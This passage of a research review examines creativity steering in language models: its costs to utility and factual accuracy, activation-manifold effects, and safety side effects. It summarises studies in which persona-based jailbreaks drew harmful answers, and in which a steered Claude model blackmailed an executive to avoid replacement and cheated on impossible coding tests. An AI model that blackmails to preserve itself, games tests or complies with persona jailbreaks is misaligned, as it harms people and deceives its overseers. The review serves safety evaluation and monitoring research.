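The best measurements of a creativity intervention's drawbacks come from CreativityNeuro, where Schapiro and colleagues scaled selected weights and raised originality ratings on the AUT, but utility ratings fell. The top-rated steered answer they print is to turn a book into a giant marimba by hollowing out its pages and gluing in strips of wood. Raters placed it 1.12 standard deviations above their own average for originality and 0.42 below it for utility. The top-rated unsteered answer, a planter made from a book, was 0.58 above average for originality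 and 0.20 below for utility.

Schapiro and colleagues argue that the lower utility is an expected by-product of novelty. Even among unsteered answers, the more original ones were rated less useful (*r* = −0.49), and so were the more surprising ones (*r* = −0.64). Based on the first correlation, an average gain of 0.36 standard deviations in originality should come with a loss of about 0.18 standard deviations in utility. A larger loss would mean that steering lowers utility more than the added originality would predict. Schapiro and colleagues chart the losses but do not make this comparison.

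The researchers instead calculated a hypervolume, which measures how good the best available compromises are. With two ratings, it is the area covered by rectangles that stretch from zero to each answer. Answers rated (80, 20) and (50, 60) together cover an area of 3,600. A third answer rated (40, 50) adds nothing, because the second one beats it on both ratings. The steered answers covered a 15.2% larger volume when rated on originality, surprise and utility, but the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.18). Weak answers don't lower the hypervolume, so it is more informative for someone who will pick the best of many answers than for someone who asks once.

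Loss of factual knowledge is easier to measure. Schapiro and colleagues tested each model on 500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, and repeated the test with five random seeds. Scaling the weights lowered accuracy by an average of 3.13 percentage points.

They then tried to protect factual knowledge. The original method scales weights that score high on creative prompts but not on uncreative ones. They also calculated importance scores on 20 MMLU questions and excluded every weight that ranked high on those, which roughly halved the number of scaled weights. Accuracy fell by a further 0.71 points, while the DAT score rose by another 1.33 percentiles. Accuracy should have recovered if the method had separated creative weights from factual ones. The researchers conclude that divergent thinking and factual reasoning are not separable in the weights.

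The further fall of 0.71 points may be chance. If every seed used different questions, each average is based on 15,000 answers. At an accuracy of around 65%, the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 0.55 points, or less if the researchers reused the same questions for both versions. On this estimate, the fall of 3.13 points is clearly real.

The importance score may also be bad at finding the weights that MMLU accuracy depends on, which would explain why sparing the high-scoring weights doesn't protect it. The score is high for large weights that receive large inputs, and these aren't necessarily the weights needed for a correct answer. If so, the case that the scaled weights are specific to creativity is weaker too, because the same score was used to select them. Schapiro and colleagues acknowledge that the entanglement may be an artefact of their scoring technique.

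Scaling an equal number of random weights would show whether the loss of accuracy has anything to do with creativity or would follow from any change of that size. Testing weaker settings would also help, because the researchers chose the strength for its effect on the DAT without limiting how much accuracy could be lost. A slightly weaker setting might keep most of the gain and avoid much of the loss.

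### From weights to activations

Schapiro and colleagues did not run MMLU with CAA, so the 3.13-point figure does not directly measure the effect of steering vectors. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect some loss of accuracy with steering vectors too. It treats weight changes and steering vectors as two ways of shifting the activation, although the shift depends on the input only when the weights are changed.

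To compare them, Xu and colleagues took questions with two prepared answers, one that shows a concept and one that shows its opposite. If the model gives these answers probabilities *P*₊ and *P*₋, then

preference = ln(*P*₊ / *P*₋)

utility = ln[(*P*₊ + *P*₋) / (1 − *P*₊ − *P*₋)].

Suppose the probabilities are 0.03 and 0.01 before steering and 0.018 and 0.002 afterwards. Preference rises from 1.10 to 2.20 because the answer that expresses the concept has become more likely relative to the other. Utility falls from −3.18 to −3.89 because both sensible answers have become less likely.

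In a Gemma and a Qwen model, the curves had similar shapes for steering vectors, direct changes to weights and LoRA. Preference at first grew in proportion to strength, then levelled off. Utility was highest with almost no intervention and declined as the intervention grew stronger in either direction. A trade-off like CreativityNeuro's therefore probably exists for activation steering, though its size could be quite different. Xu and colleagues tested no creativity tasks, and they trained their weight changes, whereas CreativityNeuro multiplies existing weights.

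Their utility measure would also be poor for creative work. It falls whenever probability moves away from the two prepared answers, even to a third answer that is better than both, so a method that increased variety would appear to damage the model.

### Whether novelty has to cost accuracy

Banerjee and colleagues, who reweighted the predictions of different layers, reached nearly the opposite conclusion to Schapiro and colleagues. Their divergent scores rose while convergent scores held up, and they suggest that the two abilities may be decoupled. The studies differ in almost every respect:

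| | Banerjee and colleagues | Schapiro and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Changes how much some layers count when the model picks a token | Scales selected weights throughout the model |
| Protection against implausible tokens | Excludes tokens below a tenth of the top token's probability | None |
| Measure of novelty | Techniques missing from human code; varied phrases in stories | DAT scores and human ratings |
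| Measure of cost | Correct code within the constraints; coherent stories that meet their constraints | MMLU accuracy and rated utility |
| Comparison | DoLa, for the code | The unmodified model |

The two findings may disagree mostly because they come from different tests. Solving a simple programming problem under constraints requires a working method, while MMLU mostly requires knowledge of a particular subject. A model could forget some facts about law or medicine and still write a correct loop, so both findings could be true.

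The rule against implausible tokens probably matters as well. However strongly Banerjee and colleagues favour unusual predictions, the model can only choose tokens that already have a reasonable probability at its final layer, which should keep most code working. CreativityNeuro changes the final predictions, so such a filter could not correct a multiple-choice answer once the wrong letter has become the most likely one.

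A small loss could also have gone unnoticed in the code tests, because few of the solutions were correct and within the constraints to begin with, which left the convergent scores little room to fall. The comparison was with DoLa, so the result does not show that the method is harmless relative to an ordinary model. Banerjee and colleagues call the result preliminary. Both studies used Llama 3.1 8B, so it would be practical to run both interventions on both sets of tests in that model, and doing so would settle much of the dispute.

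### Leaving the region of normal activations

Many researchers think that steering damages text because moving activations in a straight line takes them out of the region where they normally lie (the activation manifold). Later layers were not trained on activations outside that region. Xu and colleagues base their account on this idea, and curves derived from it fit their measurements well. But they assume that quality declines with distance from the region, so the good fit is not independent evidence that it does.

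More direct evidence comes from concepts with a known order. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which month comes four months after January. The average activations for the twelve answers form a loop. On a circle with January at (1, 0) and July at (−1, 0), a straight path between them would pass through (0, 0), which is equally far from every month, while a path around the circle would pass through April at (0, 1).

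Steering along the curve moved probability in the model's answers smoothly from each concept to its neighbour. Steering along the straight line made probability jump between concepts that aren't neighbours, and near the middle of the line unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any single concept. Experiments with weekdays, letters and ages gave similar results. Creativity has no such natural order, so it is unclear what the corresponding curve would be.

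In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), a model's numerical predictions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100, and the researchers steered its centre from 300 towards 700. Steering in a straight line left the curved region, and the predictions were spread much more widely by the time the centre reached 500. Steering along the region kept the spread close to 100. The wider spread would look like an improvement in a study that measured only variety.

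The simplest remedy is to restore each activation's original length after adding the steering vector, as von Rütte and colleagues did for creativity. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) reports better fluency with safeguards that include this step, though perplexity and repetition still worsen sharply beyond the chosen strength. Adding the vector can also turn an activation in an abnormal direction without making it longer. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) compares ordinary CAA with versions that restore the length or control the angle, to find out which matters. *Angular Steering* (2025) replaces addition with a rotation inside a two-dimensional plane. This leaves everything outside the plane unchanged, which, according to the paper, preserves coherence.

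Other remedies steer along the curved region of activations instead of in a straight line. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) measures curvature as the ratio of the distance between activations along the region to the straight-line distance. A ratio well above 1 indicates strong curvature. The paper's nonlinear method did better than straight steering with PCA directions, particularly where the ratio was high. *PersonaManifold* (2026) uses the same ratio for personas and finds that the curved and straight paths are nearly the same where the ratio is low.

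Activations can also be corrected after steering. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) describes a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, that learns what normal activations look like and moves steered ones back towards them. For SAE features in an 8-billion-parameter Llama base model, this improved the balance between expressing the concept and staying fluent.

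*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026), the newest of these studies, suggests that steering in a straight line may work well enough after a small correction. It identifies the directions in which a slight change to the steering vector affects behaviour most, and removes them from the vector. The corrected vector has a cosine similarity above 0.974 with the original and is less than 3% shorter, but it did better than standard CAA in open-ended generation in all 25 conditions tested. At a similarity of 0.974, the removed component is about 23% as long as the original vector, so a fairly minor component seems to cause much of the harm.

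These results mostly concern control and fluency, so it is unclear whether the remedies would help creativity. The normal region reflects a model's usual behavior, including mode collapse. Returning an activation to this region might repair a broken sentence but also bring back "time is a river". Removing sharp directions seems less likely to bring the metaphor back, because it leaves most of the steering in place.

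### Comparisons needed to claim a gain

Comparing two methods at one setting each can be misleading, because strength affects both the gains in originality and diversity and the losses in coherence and accuracy. A fairer study would run every method at several strengths and compare originality and diversity at equal coherence. If steering scores 60 for originality at a coherence of 70, and another method scores 58 at a coherence of 85, those scores don't show that steering is better, because weakening it until its coherence also reaches 85 might lower its originality to 50. The study should check accuracy separately, preferably with questions that the model answers in its own words, because fluent text can contain invented facts.

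Researchers should compare steering alone with a good creative prompt, a range of temperatures, and steering combined with a prompt, which worked best for summaries. They should tune each alternative as much as the steering method and use new prompts for the final comparison.

Finally, the study should add random vectors of the same length at the same layers and tokens. It should use many of them, because some can damage the text much more than others. If the random vectors leave the text more coherent than the creativity direction does, the researchers should also test them at a higher strength that makes coherence equal. If the creativity direction raises originality no more than the random vectors do, the study has not shown that its effect is specific to creativity.

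## What steering does to safety behaviour

No study appears to have measured refusals, deception or harmful compliance (answering requests that a model should refuse) while steering a model for creativity or diversity. Schapiro and colleagues tested CreativityNeuro's effect on factual knowledge, but not on any of these behaviours. The available evidence is indirect because it comes from researchers who steered models for other purposes.

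There is reason to expect that steering for creativity or diversity affects refusals. *Steering Externalities* (2026) and *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) both found that steering along directions that seem harmless can weaken them. Refusals might also be sensitive to steering for diversity because they are repetitive. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) describes the typical refusal as a fixed apology followed by a statement that the model can't help. According to *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), safety requires answers that converge, while creative uses reward answers that diverge. Steering that lowers the probability of a model's most likely answer could therefore make it refuse less often. But it might only change the wording, since there are many ways to decline a request.

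The texts that researchers contrast could matter too. CreativityNeuro's shortest prompt set has "State a fact" and "Be accurate" on the uncreative side, so a steering vector built from it would point away from accuracy as well as towards creativity.

### How researchers found the Assistant Axis

The most relevant safety research concerns the helpful assistant character that companies train their models to play. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a direction that represents this character in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. (A different Lu built NeoCoder.)

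They had each model play 275 roles, such as a gamer, an oracle and a jester. For each role, they asked the model 240 questions under each of five different instructions, which produced 1,200 answers. They discarded answers in which the model did not take on the role, then averaged the residual-stream activations over the remaining answers to get a vector for the role.

The first principal component, the direction along which the roles varied most, was much the same in all three models. Bards, tricksters and ghosts were near one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants were near the other. On a scale from 0 to 1 between the two most extreme roles, the models' default character was 0.03 from the evaluators' end. On each of the next nine components, it was at least 0.27 from either end.

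Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as a difference in means:

*a* = (mean activation as the default assistant) − (mean of the role vectors).

This direction had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the first PCA component at each model's middle layer.

### Moving a model away from its assistant character

When Lu and colleagues steered models slightly away from the assistant, the models took on other characters more readily. When Qwen was asked to act as a debugger and give its name, the unsteered response identified it as a language model, while the steered response introduced it as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose, especially in Llama and Gemma.

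The researchers measured harmful compliance with 1,100 jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. Each one told the model to play a character likely to comply. The models gave harmful answers to between 65.3% and 88.5% of these prompts, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when given the harmful question alone. Steering towards the assistant significantly reduced the harmful answers, and the model often gave a harmless answer instead of refusing. Steering away from it increased them slightly, though the text deteriorated at high steering strengths.

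The slight increase is hard to interpret because the jailbreaks already worked most of the time, leaving little room for the rate to rise. For creativity steering, it would be more useful to know what happens to the 0.5% to 4.5% rate on plain harmful questions.

Distance from the assistant character also doesn't make a model harmful by itself. In another experiment, Lu and colleagues had the model answer an innocent question in a role, then asked it a harmful one. The model tended to give more harmful answers in roles further from the assistant, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. But it gave more harmful answers as a demon than as an angel, although the two roles are about equally far from the assistant.

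The researchers also developed a safeguard called activation capping, which steers only when an activation has moved too far from the assistant. If *a* has length 1 and *h*·*a* is the reading along it, then

*h*(capped) = *h* + max(τ − *h*·*a*, 0) *a*.

For example, if *a* is (0, 1), the activation (2, 1) has a reading of 1. With a threshold τ of 3, the activation becomes (2, 3). An activation with a reading of 4 stays the same.

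Lu and colleagues set the threshold at about the default assistant's average reading and applied it to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. This reduced harmful answers to the jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering performance on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. They used results from these same tests to choose the layers and threshold, so the figures may be slightly optimistic. None of the tests measures originality or variety, so capping might make a model's writing duller without affecting its scores.

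### Whether creativity lies on the same axis

Several results suggest that creative style and the loss of the assistant character overlap. The poet role was among the least similar to the default assistant in both Gemma and Qwen. When Lu and colleagues steered a base version of Llama towards the assistant, it described itself less often as creative, curious or open-minded. The theatrical prose also resembles the text von Rütte and colleagues got by steering with their creativity direction.

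Other results suggest that the overlap is only partial. In simulated conversations, models stayed within the assistant's normal range while helping with ordinary writing, but moved away from it when users asked for a specific authorial voice, such as one that was "rougher, more ironic". In Gemma, the second PCA component ran from roles that Lu and colleagues call informal or creative, such as playwright and podcaster, to systematic ones such as theorist. PCA components are at right angles, so at least some of what distinguishes creative roles in Gemma is separate from the first component. But this interpretation relies on the names of the roles, and Lu and colleagues did not steer along the second component.

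A direct test would start with a creativity direction *v* and the Assistant Axis *a* from the same layer of the same model. A strongly negative cosine similarity would suggest that they overlap. Researchers could then remove the overlap and steer with the remainder:

*v*(rest) = *v* − (*v*·*a*) *a*.

Suppose the assistant direction *a* is (1, 0) and the creativity direction *v* is (−0.6, 0.8). Removing the part of *v* that lies along *a* leaves a remainder of (0, 0.8), and adding this remainder to an activation does not change the activation's component along *a*. If steering with *v* raised both originality and harmful compliance, but steering with the remainder raised only originality, the two effects would be separable. If the remainder raised neither, the creative gain would depend on leaving the assistant character.

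Removing the refusal-related component of a steering vector might not stop the vector from increasing harmful compliance, because later layers can turn the remainder into something that affects refusals. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* reports that removing this component only partly restored safety.

### Emotion directions that changed blackmail and cheating

Directions can have serious effects that their names don't suggest. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They had it write short stories about characters who felt one of 171 emotions, without naming the emotion. They averaged the model's activations for each emotion, subtracted the average over all emotions, and removed the main patterns found in emotionally neutral dialogues.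 They stress that the resulting directions represent concepts of emotions and are not evidence that the model feels anything.

In one of their tests, the model works as an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns that another AI system will replace it, and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Without steering, the model blackmailed him in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" direction, scaled to 5% of the length of a typical activation, raised the rate to 72%. Subtracting the "calm" direction raised it to 66%. Adding "calm" or subtracting "desperate" lowered it to 0%.

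These rates are for an early version of Sonnet 4.5 in an artificial scenario. The researchers did not use the final version because it was so likely to recognise the test that it never blackmailed anyone. The differences between directions are more informative than the rates. If steering had only disturbed the model, adding and subtracting the same direction should not have had such different effects.

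Sofroniew and colleagues also gave the model seven programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. They measured how often it cheated, for example by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The rate rose from about 5% when they subtracted the "desperate" direction to about 70% when they added it. In one printed example, the steered model cheated with no obvious sign of desperation in its text, so checking the output for a desperate tone would not have caught it.

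No emotion direction was safe in every respect. Adding "calm" reduced blackmail and cheating but made the model more sycophantic, while subtracting calm made it harsher. Adding anger at a low strength raised the blackmail rate. At a high strength, the model told the whole company about the affair instead of using it for blackmail, which would count as an improvement on a test that measured only blackmail.

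The direction for "inspired", the emotion closest to creativity, makes the tokens "creativity", "passionate" and "inspiring" more likely. This doesn't show whether steering with it would make writing more original or change safety behaviour.

### Safety changes that capability tests miss

Creativity studies that test only knowledge and coherence could miss a large change in safety. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*. They studied a technique that adds a direction for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning, so that the model has less need to learn the trait itself, and removes the direction afterwards.

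Three models were fine-tuned on data that encouraged hallucination, and the hallucination direction was added at different strengths. At the highest strength, the share of harmful answers on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, fell from 61.0% to 22.0% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 72.3% to 4.4% in Qwen2.5-7B, probably in part because steering counteracted damage from the fine-tuning data. Coherence did not fall, and MMLU accuracy varied by at most 2.1 points at any strength. These capability scores did not reflect the improvement in safety, and they would not have reflected a decline either.

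The safety tests also gave conflicting results. When Tang and colleagues used a sycophancy direction on Llama, harmful answers rose from 8.2% to 11.9% on HarmBench but fell from 8.5% to about 6.5% on the unsafe prompts in XSTest. Each result comes from a single run, so some of these smaller changes may be due to chance. Because the technique acts during training, the results don't predict what a creativity direction would do during use.

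### Possible benefits for testing and monitoring

More varied answers could help testers find rare failures, which is one reason researchers have proposed diversity methods for testing. If a model gives an unsafe answer with probability *p*, the chance of seeing at least one in *N* independent answers is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If each answer independently has a 0.1% chance of being unsafe, the chance of getting at least one unsafe answer in 100 is about 10%. If more varied sampling raised the chance per answer to 1%, the chance of getting at least one would be about 63%. *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that diverse sampling exposes unsafe answers that ordinary sampling rarely produces. That argument is about sampling tokens, so it doesn't show that steering for diversity would expose the same failures. Steering might even create failures that the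 unsteered model would practically never produce, so testers would have to check how likely each failure is without steering.

Researchers could also use directions to monitor a model without changing it. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the "desperate" direction was more active on versions of the blackmail scenario that led to more blackmail, before the model began to answer. They suggest that strong activity could trigger human review. Lu and colleagues propose tracking the Assistant Axis during conversations. However, its correlations with harmful answers were 0.39 to 0.52, so it accounts for only 15% to 27% of the variation in them and could only be one warning sign among several.

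Monitoring can also begin before training. *Genesis Steering* (2026) describes earlier work that compares candidate training data with the direction for a trait, to flag data that will change a model's behaviour. Monitoring a creativity direction might similarly show when a model starts inventing things in response to a factual question. This would require the direction to track invention and not just a playful tone or an eventful subject.

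### A sufficient safety test

A safety test of creativity steering should use the strength that produces the creative gain, since a weaker setting could be safe but fail to make the model more creative. It should compare the steered model with the unsteered one and with the same controls as a test of the creative gain, which are random vectors and a prompt that asks for creativity. If possible, the prompt should increase originality about as much as steering does.

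The test questions should include both harmful requests and harmless ones that sound dangerous. In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), models refused between 0.26% and 40.70% of harmless requests, although several models almost never complied with harmful ones. A single refusal rate would hide this difference. The test should also include factual questions, and tasks in which the model could cheat or mislead the user. *MetaSteer* (2026), which introduces a new steering method, checks both refusals and truthfulness, so such a test is practical.

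Incoherent answers need a separate category, because otherwise a steering method could appear safe when it had only ruined the text. *REINS* (2026) sorts answers to harmful requests into harmful answers, clear refusals, other safe answers and unusable text. An answer that begins with a disclaimer but then gives dangerous details counts as harmful.

Researchers should also collect several answers to each prompt, because steering for diversity could spread failures across more prompts without changing their average rate. Suppose a model always gives a harmful answer to one of 100 prompts and never to the others. If steering gives every prompt a 1% chance of a harmful answer, the average is still 1%. But with ten answers per prompt, the number of prompts that produce at least one harmful answer would rise from one to about ten.

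The test also needs enough prompts. With one answer to each of 500 prompts, an increase in harmful answers from 2% to 4% means 20 instead of 10, which could be chance. If a larger test confirmed the increase, a similar increase with random vectors would suggest that steering disturbs the model in general. A similar increase from prompting the model to be creative would suggest that asking for creativity carries the same risk. If the increase appeared only with the creativity direction, researchers would have good reason to check whether that direction overlaps with refusal or the Assistant Axis.
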